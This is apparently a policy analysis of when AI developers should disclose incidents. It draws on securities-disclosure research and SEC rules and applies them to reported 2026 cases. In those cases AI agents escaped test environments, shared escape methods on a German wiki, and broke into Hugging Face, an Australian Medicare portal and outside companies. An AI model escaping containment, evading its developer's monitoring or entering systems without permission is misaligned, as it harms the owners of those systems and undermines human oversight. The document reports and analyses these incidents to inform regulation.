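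The closest parallel to an AI incident is a cyberattack. Investors eventually see a company's earnings whatever its managers do, but they may never hear of an attack. In *Do Firms Under-Report Information on Cyber-Attacks?*, Amir, Levi and Livne (2018) compared attacks that companies disclosed voluntarily with those they withheld and outsiders later discovered. Disclosed attacks were associated with a fall of about 0.7% in the value of the company's shares, and withheld attacks with a fall of about 3.6% in the month of discovery. Amir, Levi and Livne take this as evidence that managers withhold the more serious attacks, and they recommend tighter disclosure rules.

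Part of the gap could have other causes. Investors may punish the concealment as well as the attack, and outsiders may be more likely to find serious attacks than trivial ones. Attacks that nobody ever found are missing from the data. Even so, the two figures give a rough idea of the incentive to conceal. If withheld attacks were no worse than disclosed ones, a manager would choose between a certain loss of 0.7% and a possible loss of 3.6%, and concealment would have the smaller expected loss whenever the chance of discovery was below about 19%. If withheld attacks were worse, disclosing them would have cost more than 0.7%, and concealment would have the smaller expected loss at higher chances of discovery too.

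Managers' share trading gives more direct evidence that some of them withhold bad news knowingly. In later work, Amir, Levi and Livne compared insiders' trading in the 30 days after managers learned of an attack with their trading in the month before. They found significant abnormal trading in the cases that companies withheld. A manager who trades on an attack must know about it and think that investors would care, so slow detection can't explain these cases. Managers were less likely to trade this way where state law clearly required a report than where disclosure was left to their judgement.

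Firms also delay bad news when large shareholders stand to gain. In *Large shareholders and disclosure strategies*, Ertimur, Sletten and Sunder (2014) studied disclosures around the end of lock-ups, the temporary bans on selling that early investors accept when a company lists. They found that firms delayed disclosures, which allowed investors to sell at better prices. The delays were longer where investors had more reason to sell, especially where venture capital firms owned more of the company, but there was no significant delay where litigation risk was high. Anthropic's first lock-up restrictions end on 15 December 2026. Its early investors have a great deal to sell, which makes delay more likely, but a newly listed company is an obvious target for lawsuits, which makes delay less likely. If Anthropic reports an incident soon after that date, it would be worth asking when the company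 first knew about it.

### Bad news on Fridays

A manager who meets every deadline can still release bad news when few people are paying attention. *Investor Inattention and Friday Earnings Announcements* (DellaVigna and Pollet, 2008) models a market in which some investors miss an announcement at first. When more investors miss it, the price moves less at first and more later, but the total change is the same. In the model, a manager who cares about today's price therefore releases sufficiently bad news on a day when investors are distracted, while one who cares only about the long-run price has no reason to prefer any particular day.

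They tested this on 143,583 quarterly earnings announcements from 1995 to mid-2006, of which 8,166 fell on a Friday. They measured the surprise in each announcement as the gap between actual earnings and analysts' median forecast, divided by the share price, and compared how prices responded to the best and worst surprises. On Fridays the immediate response was 15% smaller than on other days, and the delayed response was 70% larger. About 60% of the total response to Friday announcements was delayed, compared with 40% on other days. Friday announcements also had 8% lower trading volume and contained worse news.

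A later paper, *Market (In)Attention and the Strategic Scheduling and Timing of Earnings Announcements* (deHaan, Shevlin and Thornock, 2015), examined more than 120,000 announcements with exact times. It measured attention through news articles, the speed at which analysts revised their forecasts, downloads of 8-K filings, and Google searches, rather than inferring it from share prices. It also found worse news on Fridays, but attention was no lower than on other days, which casts doubt on the idea that firms choose Fridays because fewer people are paying attention.

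Attention did fall after the market closed. Announcements made then drew 7% fewer news articles and 19% fewer downloads, although Google searches did not change. Earnings surprises were also 70% lower. News was likewise worse and attention lower on days when many companies reported. deHaan and colleagues conclude that managers who choose Fridays either misjudge how closely people are watching or have some other motive.

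The two papers disagree about whether Friday releases work, but investors seem to know about the practice. Share prices fell when a company merely scheduled an announcement for a Friday, before it released any figures. Still, a single Friday release is weak evidence of a firm's motives. In any given year, 81.6% of firms changed the weekday of their announcement at least once, probably in most cases for ordinary scheduling reasons, so a firm that occasionally moves bad news to a quiet hour is hard to pick out.

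### Reasons for delay other than hiding

Some firms wait because they don't yet know what happened. An early report may blame the wrong system or understate the damage, and the firm then has to correct it in public. That risk is a good reason to mark a finding as preliminary, but a weaker reason to stay silent. OpenAI accepted this when it apologised for finishing its own investigation before telling the Australian government about a breach (Fischer and Presta, *AI Goes Off Script*, 2026).

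Legal risk is another common explanation for holding back bad news, since a company's own account of an incident can become evidence against it. In listed companies, however, the threat of lawsuits seems more often to lead managers to disclose bad news earlier. deHaan and colleagues cite several studies in which managers released bad news early to reduce the risk of litigation. They also cite evidence that severe price falls make shareholder lawsuits more likely, which is a reason not to let bad news accumulate. Consistent with this, Bao and colleagues found less withholding where legal risk was high. A developer without listed shares has far fewer shareholders who might sue over a late disclosure, so this pressure to report is weaker.

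A firm may also delay disclosure because others ask it to. A supplier may want to fix a flaw before attackers learn of it, and the police may want to avoid alerting a suspect. Such requests can justify withholding names and technical details for a while, but they rarely justify hiding that an incident happened. They also leave dated letters, so a regulator can check whether the request came before or after the firm decided to stay silent.

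Managers give mixed accounts of whether they treat good and bad news differently. In a survey that deHaan and colleagues cite, 53% of executives said they gave no preference to either. In another, more than a third said they would change the date of an earnings announcement depending on what was in it. Both surveys probably understate the practice, because few people like to admit to it.

### OpenAI's agents on a German wiki

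On 4 September 2026, researchers led by the Nightingale Collective published evidence that AI agents had taken over DSEwiki, a website for German software developers. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026), the site had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. The agents left roughly 17,000 posts there under more than 3,700 names, one of them "OpenAIResearcher". The agents had to complete timed research tasks, and they used the wiki to share answers and ways to escape the restricted environments they ran in.

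The agents first managed to write to the site on 24 May. In June a moderator noticed and began deleting their pages, and the agents put up backups. On 21 June someone browsed the site from OpenAI's network in San Francisco, and the editing stopped the next day. On 5 September, 76 days after that visit, OpenAI acknowledged that it had not publicly disclosed the episode.

OpenAI may not have noticed what its agents were doing in the four weeks from 24 May to 21 June, but slow detection does not plausibly explain the delay after that. The Business Times' *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehaviour, warns safety challenges remain*, a Reuters report, adds that OpenAI officials knew of the episode and chose not to disclose it.

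OpenAI's stated reason was that the wiki activity was not a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already described. It regarded misalignment, meaning behaviour that departs from what a model's developers intended, as mainly a research question, and published such findings in the documents that accompany new models. The Hugging Face intrusion had affected the security of two companies, so OpenAI handled it through its usual procedure for incidents.

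The explanation is coherent, and OpenAI had already published similar findings about its internal coding agents. But readers could not learn from those findings that agents were now misbehaving on other people's websites. The wiki posts also showed agents coordinating through an outside site and sharing ways to escape, about three weeks before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Nobody can say whether an early report would have prevented that attack, but it would have given other developers and website owners a reason to look for the same behaviour while they could still act on it. For readers, it would probably have been one of the most useful reports OpenAI could have made that summer.

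Some facts remain uncertain. The newspaper ABC Color, drawing on the same researchers, gives the period of activity as 11 May to 2 July and counts 14,666 edits by 3,103 agents. If the editing continued into July, the visit of 21 June did not end it. ABC Color also reports that the European Commission had received an incident report about the wiki from OpenAI but would not say when. It is therefore unclear whether the regulator knew as early as June, with OpenAI keeping the matter only from the public, or learned of it in September, no sooner than everyone else.

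On 16 September OpenAI released a framework for disclosing misalignment, together with six case reports. Employees can now flag an incident, and the safety and alignment teams decide whether to publish it, which they can do before they have an explanation. This addresses the gap in classification that OpenAI had blamed for its silence. But those teams still work for OpenAI, so the framework depends on whether they choose to publish cases that embarrass the company.

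### Gemini's break-ins

Google's case has clearer dates. Its Gemini model got into three companies' systems in May, during a test by Irregular, a firm that measures AI models' hacking ability for several developers. The Tribune's *Google’s Gemini breaks out of test environment to hack three external firms* explains that Irregular had told the model to retrieve data from an invented company that happened to share a name with a real one. The test should have had no internet connection, but somebody had left one open. Irregular alerted Google in late July, after the news about Hugging Face.

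Google confirmed the break-ins on 18 September, four months after they happened. It therefore apparently did not know about them for at least two of those months, but did know for about seven weeks before confirming them. By then, Google was one of the few AI developers that had not already disclosed a security lapse (Sabin, 2026, *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*).

Google said that Gemini's hacking of three companies did not warrant disclosure, because the model had done no damage and had stopped once it detected that it was in a real company's systems. It did not claim to be waiting for an investigation to end or acting at the victims' request. Engadget's *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies* adds that Google did not regard the episode as misalignment, for the same reason. Google also compared it to a bug bounty programme,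 in which a company invites outsiders to look for weaknesses in its systems and rewards them for reporting any they find. The comparison is poor because none of the three companies had invited Gemini.

Google did tell the affected companies and federal authorities, and Irregular says it notified all the relevant developers in late July, so the people who most needed to act could do so. In that respect, Google's silence did less damage than OpenAI's silence about the wiki. Google's silence mainly affected customers, investors and independent researchers, who could not take the break-ins into account when comparing Google with its rivals.

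Anthropic's case is unusually similar. Its models had also broken into three organisations during tests that involved Irregular, again because an internet connection was open by mistake. Anthropic notified Irregular and the affected companies on Monday 27 July and published its account three days later. Google took about seven weeks to disclose, and did so after a newspaper enquired. Google may have had more to check, and Anthropic could expect a warmer reception because it had searched on its own initiative. Still, difficulty alone is unlikely to explain the gap between three days and seven weeks.

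### Telling strategy from slow detection

No single observation proves that a firm chose its moment, but the possible explanations predict different records.

| Observation | Slow detection | Unfinished investigation | Choosing the moment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time from first internal record to publication | Short | Long, with work going on throughout | Long, with little work after the main facts are clear |
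| What ends the silence | The firm's own discovery | A finding that settles the main question | An outside enquiry, or worse news about others |
| Which incidents wait longest | Those that are hardest to notice | Those that are hardest to explain | Those that most embarrass the firm |
| Good news of similar complexity | Equally slow | Equally slow | Faster |
| Insiders' share dealing before publication | Normal | Normal | Possibly abnormal |

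Anthropic's April break-in counts as slow detection under the first two rows of the table. The later parts of the wiki and Gemini delays look deliberate, because in both cases the firm knew about the incident for weeks and outsiders made it public. Both cases became public on a Friday, but researchers and journalists chose the day, so the timing is not evidence of the firms' motives.

A company that stays silent may not be trying to deceive anyone. Both companies said that the event fell outside what they disclose, and the people who decided may have believed it. A written rule from before the incident would support that explanation. OpenAI conceded that neither it nor the industry had a standard for such cases, so its staff were using their judgement on a question in which the company had an interest. A regulator could ask for the record of the decision, including who made it and when, what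 reasons they wrote down, and whether anyone discussed the likely press coverage.

Insider dealing is a weak test of whether these firms held back bad news. OpenAI had no listed shares, and three break-ins that did no damage would barely move the share price of a company as large as Alphabet, Google's parent, so Alphabet's managers had no reason to trade on them.

The remaining rows require many incidents. An analyst could list every incident a developer detected, with the dates of detection and publication, and check whether the developer took longer to publish embarrassing incidents than equally complicated ones that made it look good. OpenAI's six case reports cannot be used for this test, because the company selected them and said that they were neither a complete list nor a guide to how often misalignment occurs. The analyst would also need the incidents that the developer decided not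 to publish, which are only in its internal log.

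## Choosing what starts the clock

A reporting clock is the time a rule allows between a starting point, such as discovery, and the report. The starting point can matter more than the amount of time allowed, although debate tends to centre on the amount. Suppose a developer discovers a break-in on day 1 and decides on day 60 that it was serious. A rule that allows 15 days from discovery requires a report by day 16, while one that allows 72 hours from the decision requires it by day 63, or later if the developer delays the decision.

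### Five possible starting points

No one can change when an incident occurred, so occurrence is the hardest starting point to manipulate. But a company can't report an incident it hasn't noticed. A clock that started at occurrence would have expired long before July, when Anthropic found its April break-in. A regulator would have to either punish the company for slow detection or excuse the time before detection, which amounts to starting the clock at detection.

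The developer largely controls the date of detection because it decides how closely to monitor its systems. It can postpone that date by monitoring less, or by arguing that an alert did not count as detection until somebody senior understood it. OpenAI's monitoring tool raised an alert about its agents on 27 June 2026, but the company dates its detection of the Hugging Face intrusion to 19 July. A rule can limit this argument by treating anything an employee or contractor knows as known to the company.

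New York's RAISE Act, a law on frontier developers that takes effect in 2027, starts the clock when a developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to form a reasonable belief that one has, according to Gluck's *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*. California's SB 53 counts from discovery. Reasonable belief begins when the facts a company holds would persuade a sensible person that an incident has probably happened. A company can still delay it by leaving the evidence scattered among teams that don't talk to each other, but a regulator who later reads the files can argue that the clock started earlier than the company says.

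Confirmed attribution often depends on two organisations, and a developer can postpone it by not asking the victim for records or by answering the victim's questions slowly. It is a poor starting point for a duty to warn. If the clock started there, Hugging Face would have had no duty to warn its users until 20 July, four days after it did so. Confirmed attribution is a better starting point for a duty to explain the cause.

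A company has the most control when the clock starts with its own finding that an event is important enough to report. It decides when to meet, how much analysis to do first and what to conclude. If it concludes that the event is unimportant, the clock never starts.

### The SEC's rule on cyberattacks

Under the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) rule on cyberattacks, the clock starts when a listed company decides that an incident is material. Since 18 December 2023, the company has had four business days from that decision to report the incident under Item 1.05 of Form 8-K. It must make the decision "without unreasonable delay" after discovering the incident. The SEC had first proposed a stricter standard, "as soon as practicable", according to Hunton's *SEC Finalizes Cybersecurity Disclosure Requirements* (2023), a law firm's note.

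The company is not allowed to wait for its investigation to end before deciding. It can postpone the filing only if the US Attorney General asks in writing for a delay because disclosure would endanger national security or public safety. Edmonds (2024) notes that companies can request such a delay.

Most early filings came soon after the company detected the incident. The law firm Paul Hastings studied 75 disclosures that 48 companies made up to October 2024. *Form 8-K Item 1.05 Cybersecurity Incident Disclosure Trends* (Morrison, 2025) reports that 32% of the filings came within four days of detection and another 46% within five to eight days. These companies evidently did not spend months deciding whether the incident was material. But the sample includes only companies that filed, so it would miss a company that deliberated for three months and then decided the attack was immaterial.

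Outsiders usually cannot check compliance either. Of 71 filings that the data vendor edgar.tools examined, only 12 gave the date of the materiality decision, and nine of those met the deadline. For the other 59, outsiders can't tell when the clock started. Greenberg Traurig's *SEC Cybersecurity Disclosure Trends* (2025), another law firm's review, found the same gap in later amendments, where companies have four business days to report new information but don't state when they obtained it.

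According to the review, many companies at first used Item 1.05 for incidents they did not consider material, possibly because they feared that the SEC would later disagree. In May 2024 SEC staff told them to use Item 8.01 for such cases, which covers voluntary disclosure of other events. From April 2024 to February 2025, 41 companies reported new incidents, 26 under Item 8.01 and 15 under Item 1.05. Six of the 15 described a material effect on their finances or operations, whereas no company had done so before April 2024. An Item 1.05 filing therefore became better evidence that an attack was serious. But most incidents were now reported under Item 8.01, which has no deadline or required contents, and those filings were considerably shorter.

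Later counts show that the shift lasted. compliancehub.wiki (2026) cites figures from the law firm Debevoise showing that, by May 2026, 29 companies had filed under Item 1.05 and 50 under Item 8.01, with five in both groups. Only a few of the 50 later declared their incident material. *Grounded Event Extraction from SEC 8-K Filings with a Fine-Grained Taxonomy* (2026) used a language model to classify filings by their content instead of their heading. It found 309 filings about cyber incidents since 2022, only 48 under Item 1.05. After the rule took effect, companies still filed about two thirds of such reports under other headings.

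News filed under a voluntary heading can still be important. In the same paper, companies mostly used Item 8.01 to report nine of the fifteen kinds of event with the largest share-price reactions. These included clinical trial results, which moved a company's shares by nearly three times their normal daily variation. An investor who followed only the mandatory cyber filings would miss most reported incidents and could not assume that the missed ones were minor.

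*Market Reactions to Material Cybersecurity Incidents* (Block, 2025) measured price reactions to 54 Item 1.05 filings. From the day before the filing to five trading days after it, the shares fell by 3.07% on average. Companies worth less than $2 billion lost 7.49%, while larger ones gained 0.43%. The vendor's data show a similar overall decline, with 41 of 61 shares falling and a median change of −2.4%.

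These estimates are rough because Block did not subtract the market's movement, and any fall that followed an earlier leak would lie outside the window. He also treated each filing as a separate incident, although 15 of the 36 companies filed more than once and Paul Hastings found that companies often file repeatedly about the same attack. Still, the filings probably contain news for investors in small companies. The result for larger firms suggests that the share price of a company of Anthropic's size may show little.

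Older evidence suggests that investors learn less from late filings. *The Relevance of Form 8-K Reports* found that share prices reacted significantly on the filing date only when companies filed within seven calendar days of the event. Prices had often moved near the time of the event, so investors were probably getting the news elsewhere. Readers of AI incident reports often have no other source, because the event took place in a private test. Starting the clock later would leave them uninformed for longer.

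The rule was still in force in May 2026, and the SEC had not yet brought a case specifically for a late Item 1.05 filing. The SEC has received a petition to rescind the item, and its *Comments on Joint Petition for Rulemaking* (2025) lists responses from a bank, a manufacturers' association and several consumer groups. An AI rule that copied the SEC's design could avoid the design's main weakness by requiring each report to state when the company discovered the incident and when it decided the incident was important.

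### The Medicare portal

On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent entered an Australian portal that holds statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and reached both public and non-public files. OpenAI found the breach in August, during a review of past activity that it began after the Hugging Face intrusion. It notified the Australian government on 10 September by e-mailing a public mailbox.

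No deadline in the American rules applied to that notice, but the dates show how much the starting point would have mattered. Fischer and Presta say OpenAI gave notice a month after discovering the breach, so it probably found the breach around 10 August. The table applies deadlines of 72 hours and 15 days, both used in American state laws.

| The clock starts when | Date | Notice due within 72 hours | Notice due within 15 days |
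|---|---|---|---|
| The agent gains access | 18 June | 21 June | 3 July |
| OpenAI identifies the breach | about 10 August | about 13 August | about 25 August |
| OpenAI is confident in its findings | shortly before 10 September | by 13 September | by 25 September |

If the clock had started at access, notice would have been due weeks before OpenAI knew of the breach. If it had started when OpenAI identified the breach, notice would have been due in August, two to four weeks before the e-mail. Starting it at reasonable belief would have given the same date or a slightly earlier one, since OpenAI must have had grounds for suspicion by the time it identified the breach. Waiting for attribution would have added little delay, because OpenAI found the breach in its own agents' records.

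If OpenAI identified the breach on or after 26 August, its e-mail met a 15-day deadline. The e-mail would have missed a 72-hour deadline even if OpenAI had identified the breach on the last day of August.

OpenAI was on time if the clock starts only when the company is confident. The company has described its own practice in similar terms. The Straits Times' *OpenAI backs Singapore’s call for AI incident transparency* quotes Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, as saying on 15 October that once OpenAI is "confident" that it has identified something, it immediately contacts the affected organisation. Nobody outside the company can observe when its staff became confident.

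Lehane also said that the review covered 50 petabytes of data, with AI flagging material for people to examine. This helps explain why OpenAI took until August to find a breach from June, but not why it then waited another month. He conceded that the company "should have been a lot faster". In a review this large, flagged material may wait days before anyone reads it, so anyone writing a rule that counts from detection has to decide whether the clock starts when AI flags the material or when a person reads it.

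Lehane added that some governments prefer a thorough analysis, while others want to hear at once. That is a problem for a company operating in many countries, but it doesn't justify waiting when the affected government has expressed no preference, since a full analysis can follow an early notice. Two days before Lehane spoke, Singapore had asked for immediate notice. He promised to alert its agencies once OpenAI was confident, but said the company was waiting to see whether the government would set a timeline.

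A rule must also define what stops the clock. An e-mail to a public mailbox can satisfy a duty to send a notice without reaching anyone who can secure the portal. A better rule would name the recipient and keep the clock running until that recipient confirms receipt, or at least until the sender has tried a second channel.

### What counts as a critical safety incident

A clock starts only if the law covers that kind of event. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 each require frontier developers to report a "critical safety incident". Arnold and Llerena point out that all three laws define the term identically.

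The definition has four parts. Two cover death or injury caused by loss of control of a model, or by access to or tampering with its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. A third covers harm from a catastrophic risk, which in these laws means a risk of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The fourth requires no harm and applies when a model deceives its developer to get round the developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to produce that behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk".

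The Hugging Face intrusion injured nobody and caused far less than a billion dollars of damage, so only the last part could cover it. Arnold and Llerena go through its conditions. The agents bypassed restrictions and tried to complete OpenAI's test with stolen information, which could count as deceiving the developer. But they may just have used every means available to finish the task, and in July nobody outside OpenAI knew whether they had tried to hide what they were doing. The August reports on the agents' unauthorised message board strengthened the case that they had evaded controls, but using a forbidden channel is not necessarily deception.

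The condition about testing is easier to meet. OpenAI designed its hacking test for a closed environment, and nothing suggests that the test was meant to get a model to deceive OpenAI or attack a real company.

Arnold and Llerena regard the condition about catastrophic risk as the hardest to satisfy. Almost any improvement in a model's abilities increases the damage it could do, and a break-in with limited financial harm is far less serious than mass injury. However, the laws' definition of catastrophic risk, as Gluck summarises it, expressly includes a model that carries out a cyberattack without meaningful human intervention, or one that evades its developer's control. The Hugging Face agents arguably did both, so a regulator could reasonably say that their success made a larger event of the same kind more likely. But the definition sets no threshold for a "material" increase, so a developer's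 lawyers could defend either answer.

An incident must also meet all of the conditions to be reportable. Suppose a lawyer thinks the chance of meeting them is 70% for deception, 80% for the nature of the test and 30% for catastrophic risk. If the conditions are independent, the chance that the incident is reportable is only about 17%. A company acting on such advice could stay silent in good faith. According to Fischer and Presta, no AI breakout had clearly met the definition as of the end of November 2026.

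Arnold and Llerena's most persuasive objection is that the law requires a developer to answer the questions that a report is supposed to help answer. It may take weeks to investigate whether a model deceived its developer and what that implies about future risk. New York's reasonable-belief test does not remove this problem, because the developer still needs reason to believe that a critical safety incident has happened, including that catastrophic risk has increased. The 72 hours may therefore not begin even when the break-in is certain.

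European law has a similar difficulty. The AI Act's definition of a "serious incident" arguably excludes the Hugging Face intrusion, although the European Commission's non-binding guidance includes cybersecurity breaches. OpenAI reported the intrusion to the EU's AI Office anyway, but the Office judged the report insufficient and opened an investigation.

### The case for a high threshold

A narrow definition spares regulators a large number of minor reports and saves developers the cost of writing them. In *Remarks by Chair Atkins on Disclosure Reform and Shareholder Proposal Policy* (2026), SEC chair Paul Atkins argued for this approach to company disclosure in general. He cited Supreme Court justice Thurgood Marshall's warning that trivial information can bury shareholders and leave them worse informed, and added that companies spend heavily on lawyers and accountants to prepare it.

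The early Item 1.05 filings support part of this argument. When companies filed immaterial incidents under a heading meant for material ones, investors learned less from the heading. Broad reporting duties may also discourage developers from looking for problems, because every search could create more reports to write.

The argument about cost is weaker for incident notices. Atkins was speaking mainly about annual reports and proxy statements, the long documents that shareholders receive before votes. California requires only the date of the incident, the reason it qualifies, a short plain description and whether the developer was using the model internally. A company could write this in an hour, but its lawyers might need days to decide whether an event meets the present definition. A broader definition with simpler conditions could therefore cost less per incident, even if it produced more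 reports.

A flood of reports is not inevitable either. The Debevoise count includes 74 companies over nearly two and a half years, a small share of American listed companies, even though any company could file voluntarily. The number would certainly be higher under a duty to report every intrusion. Vague thresholds can also produce excess reports. According to Mayer Brown's *Chair Atkins Addresses Materiality And Shareholder Proposal Reform* (2026), Atkins acknowledged that a more flexible standard would reduce immaterial disclosure only if companies used their discretion to leave things out. Whether a company reports everything or nothing under a vague standard may depend on how cautious it is.

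Arnold and Llerena accept much of the concern about the burden of reporting. They would keep narrow definitions for demanding reports and use wider ones for short notices, let companies submit less urgent cases periodically, and require a minimum level of risk assessment so that a developer gains nothing by not looking for risks. This seems the better compromise because the more work a report takes, the fewer incidents would require one.

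### Harm, surprise and near misses

A trigger based on harm is the easiest to verify, because an injury or a financial loss usually leaves evidence outside the developer. It also produces the fewest reports. But it comes too late to prevent the harm, and governments will usually hear of a disaster whether or not the law requires a report.

Arnold and Llerena propose that companies' reports be triggered by what would change the government's or the public's understanding of the risks. That includes unexpected behaviour, signs of advanced ability in dangerous fields such as biology and hacking, and failures of safety measures. This trigger would clearly have covered the Hugging Face intrusion.

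But if surprise starts the clock, a developer could claim afterwards that it had foreseen almost anything. It could also say that the behaviour resembled what it had already described, which was part of OpenAI's defence of its silence about the German wiki. To prevent this, a rule could require the developer to record before each test which systems the model may reach and what it may do there. Anything outside that record would trigger a report, whatever the staff later said they had expected.

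Arnold and Llerena suggest that some events may need less reporting once people understand them well, and they would let regulators adjust the rules accordingly. But a repeated failure is still informative because it shows that the earlier repair did not work. A regulator should therefore be slower to drop a category of event than it would be if it considered only how surprising the events are.

Near misses give the earliest warning but can be extremely numerous. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents. For those runs, a trigger that required death or injury would have produced no reports, and one based on behaviour outside the test's planned limits would have produced about three. Counting every run with possible internet access as a near miss would have produced roughly 141,000 reports, nearly all about runs in which the model only did its task. For near misses that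 common, a count is more useful than individual notices. An individual notice makes more sense when a safeguard failed and only chance prevented harm.

For breakouts like those of 2026, the most workable trigger is probably an AI system entering, or trying to enter, a computer system without permission, because no one has to judge how important the event is. The clock would start when any employee or contractor had reason to believe this had happened. This trigger would have covered Hugging Face, the Medicare portal and the break-ins by Anthropic's and Google's models, without anyone having to decide whether a model had been deceptive. It might have missed the German wiki, where the agents may have needed no special access to post, so regulators would need the power to add new kinds of event as they appear.

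## How long the deadline should be

A disclosure rule needs a deadline as well as an event that starts the clock. A longer deadline gives the developer more time to find out what happened, but it also keeps everyone else uninformed for longer. The best length depends on how much each of these effects matters for the kind of incident being reported.

### Balancing speed against accuracy

Suppose that each day of waiting costs *c*, counting the harm to everybody who could have acted on the report. A wrong report costs *F*, perhaps because its readers repair the wrong thing. After *d* days of investigation, the chance that the report is wrong has fallen to e^(−*kd*), where *k* measures how fast the investigation progresses. The total expected cost is

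*C*(*d*) = *cd* + *F*e^(−*kd*).

At day *d*, further waiting adds cost at a rate of *c* a day and removes expected error costs at a rate of *kF*e^(−*kd*) a day. It pays to wait until the two rates are equal, which happens at

*d* = (1/*k*) ln(*Fk*/*c*).

If *Fk* is below *c*, even the first moment of waiting costs more than it saves, so the developer should report at once. The formula assumes that a report written without any investigation is certain to be wrong. If the chance that it is wrong is only 60%, *F* should be 60% of the cost of a wrong report.

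Suppose *k* is 0.2, so each day's work removes about 18% of the remaining chance of error, and *F* is 100. The best deadline is about 11.5 days if each day of delay does 2 units of harm, and about 3.5 days if it does 10.

| Days before reporting | Total cost if a day's delay costs 2 | Total cost if a day's delay costs 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 3.5 | 57 | 85 |
| 11.5 | 33 | 125 |
| 30 | 60 | 300 |

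These numbers are invented, and a regulator would have to estimate all three quantities for AI incidents. For *c*, it would need to know how quickly harm grows while readers are uninformed, for example how many stolen passwords still work and what they open. For *F*, it could look at how past mistaken reports changed what readers did. For *k*, it could check how soon the first findings stopped changing in past cases.

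A single incident can have several values of *k*. In the Hugging Face case, the break-in was clear within days, but the agents' aims took weeks to establish. A deadline that suits the first finding is far too short for the second, which is why many rules require an early notice and a fuller report later.

Whatever the value of *k*, the formula can't justify a wait longer than *F*/(2.72*c*), which is about 18 days in the example where *c*, the loss from a day's delay, is 2. A quick investigation is over sooner than that, and a very slow one removes too little error each day to be worth waiting for. A company therefore can't justify a long deadline just by showing that its investigations are slow.

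The formula gives a rough test of real delays. OpenAI told the Australian government about the Medicare breach roughly a month after identifying it. Waiting 31 days makes sense under the formula only if a wrong report would have done at least 84 times as much harm as a day's delay. It is hard to believe that a short message telling the portal's owner that an agent seemed to have reached non-public files would have done that much harm if it had been wrong.

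Developers that set their own deadlines would weigh their own costs, which differ from everyone else's. Suppose a developer bears only a tenth of the cost of delay, 0.2 a day instead of 2, but a wrong report costs it 200 because of lawsuits and embarrassment. With the same *k*, it would prefer to wait about 26 days. Even if it sincerely believed it was being careful, a legal deadline would still improve the outcome.

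The formula also uses the same amount of harm for each day of delay. After a password theft, most of the harm may come in the first hours, which is a reason to report sooner than the average daily harm would suggest.

### The 2004 cut in the Form 8-K deadline

Securities regulators have shortened their deadlines several times, and researchers have studied the results. The largest change came in August 2004. According to FindLaw's *SEC Adopts Amendments to Form 8-K*, most companies then had four business days to file a Form 8-K, down from five business days or 15 calendar days, depending on the event. The SEC had first proposed two business days but allowed more time after companies' advisers objected. It also extended the list of reportable events to 22.

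*The New Form 8-K Disclosures* (Lerman and Livnat, 2008) studied about 125,000 of these reports from 2005 and 2006 and found that nearly 95% arrived within four business days of the event. In an earlier sample, from 1993, a quarter of the reports missed the older and mostly longer deadlines, and bad news was late more often than good news. Companies could evidently report much faster than they had been. However, the 95% figure relies on event dates that the companies themselves supplied, and the data exclude events they never reported.

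About a third of the reports on compulsory items came on the last permitted day. Some of those companies probably needed all four days, but others may have taken that long only because they were allowed to. If so, a longer deadline would have delayed their reports unnecessarily. The formula leaves out this effect because it assumes that the developer investigates at the same pace however much time it has.

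Investors used the reports. In the three days around a filing, trading volume was on average 56% above normal, and the shares' squared abnormal returns were about two and a half times their usual size. Lerman and Livnat relied on these measures because it is often hard to predict which way the price will move. A chief executive's resignation, for instance, may be good or bad news.

Investors did not always learn everything they needed from a prompt report. After companies reported a bankruptcy, their shares fell a further 19% on average over the next 90 days, relative to similar companies, though the sample was small. Shares also drifted down after reports of a change of control, although they had not fallen significantly at first. Investors kept using the later quarterly and annual reports, and reacted more strongly to them after 2004. Lerman and Livnat suggest that investors needed these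 reports to work out what the earlier events meant for a company's results.

The study cannot show how much of the benefit came from speed, because the SEC shortened the deadline and lengthened the list of events on the same day. The older data also did not reliably separate one kind of event from another, so the same kinds of event could not be compared before and after the change. Shares tend to earn unusually high returns around earnings announcements. *The Disappearing Earnings Announcement Premium* finds that a portfolio built to capture these returns earned about 0.24 percentage points a week less after 2004. It suggests faster 8-K reporting as a possible cause, presumably because less news was left to come out with the earnings. This evidence on speed is indirect, and it is weak because much else changed in company reporting in those years.

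### Whether haste makes reports worse

Lawyers warned in 2004 that companies needed time to analyse a complicated transaction, decide whether it was reportable, draft the form and have the right people check it. They expected a shorter deadline to produce worse reports.

They were at least partly right. *Consequences of Prescribed Disclosure Timeliness* (Watkins, 2022) compared 8-Ks that the new deadline was likely to constrain with 8-Ks that it was not. After the change, the first group became shorter and contained fewer figures relative to the second. On the day of filing, the gap between well-informed and poorly informed investors widened, and investors disagreed more about what the news meant. Because both groups were under the same new law, the comparison largely rules out causes that would have affected all companies alike.

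This is the best evidence that a tight deadline has a drawback, and anyone who proposes one for AI incidents should expect less detailed reports. But Watkins measured how investors reacted when a report arrived, not what they gained by having it days earlier. A company also does less harm by leaving out a figure it hasn't checked than by publishing a false one, particularly if it can supply the right figure later.

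The harm from omitting a detail also depends on what the reader would use it for. An investor needs figures to value a company, but the owner of a compromised system can act without an estimate of the financial loss.

### Insider trades and large shareholdings

Two other reforms help to show which reports suit a short deadline. Until August 2002, directors and officers in the United States who traded in their own company's shares could wait up to ten days after the end of the month to report the trade. Someone who bought shares on 1 July could keep the purchase private until 10 August. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act cut the limit to two business days.

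Brochet (2009), in *SOX and Insider Trades*, measured share price changes over three days from the SEC's receipt of each report. The average abnormal return after a reported purchase rose from 0.59% under the old limit to 1.89% under the new one. Trading volume rose from about 1% above normal to 12% above. We would expect these increases if investors had previously been receiving old news.

The results for sales were less clear. The average fall in share price after a reported sale shrank from 0.28% to 0.11%, but after Brochet controlled for pre-planned sales and the risk of lawsuits, the fall was larger than before the reform. After the reform, insiders became less likely to sell just before bad news, so part of the change in share-price reactions may reflect differences in the trades being reported. The drop in such sales may also be a benefit of the shorter deadline, since a sale reported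 within two days is harder to explain if bad news follows.

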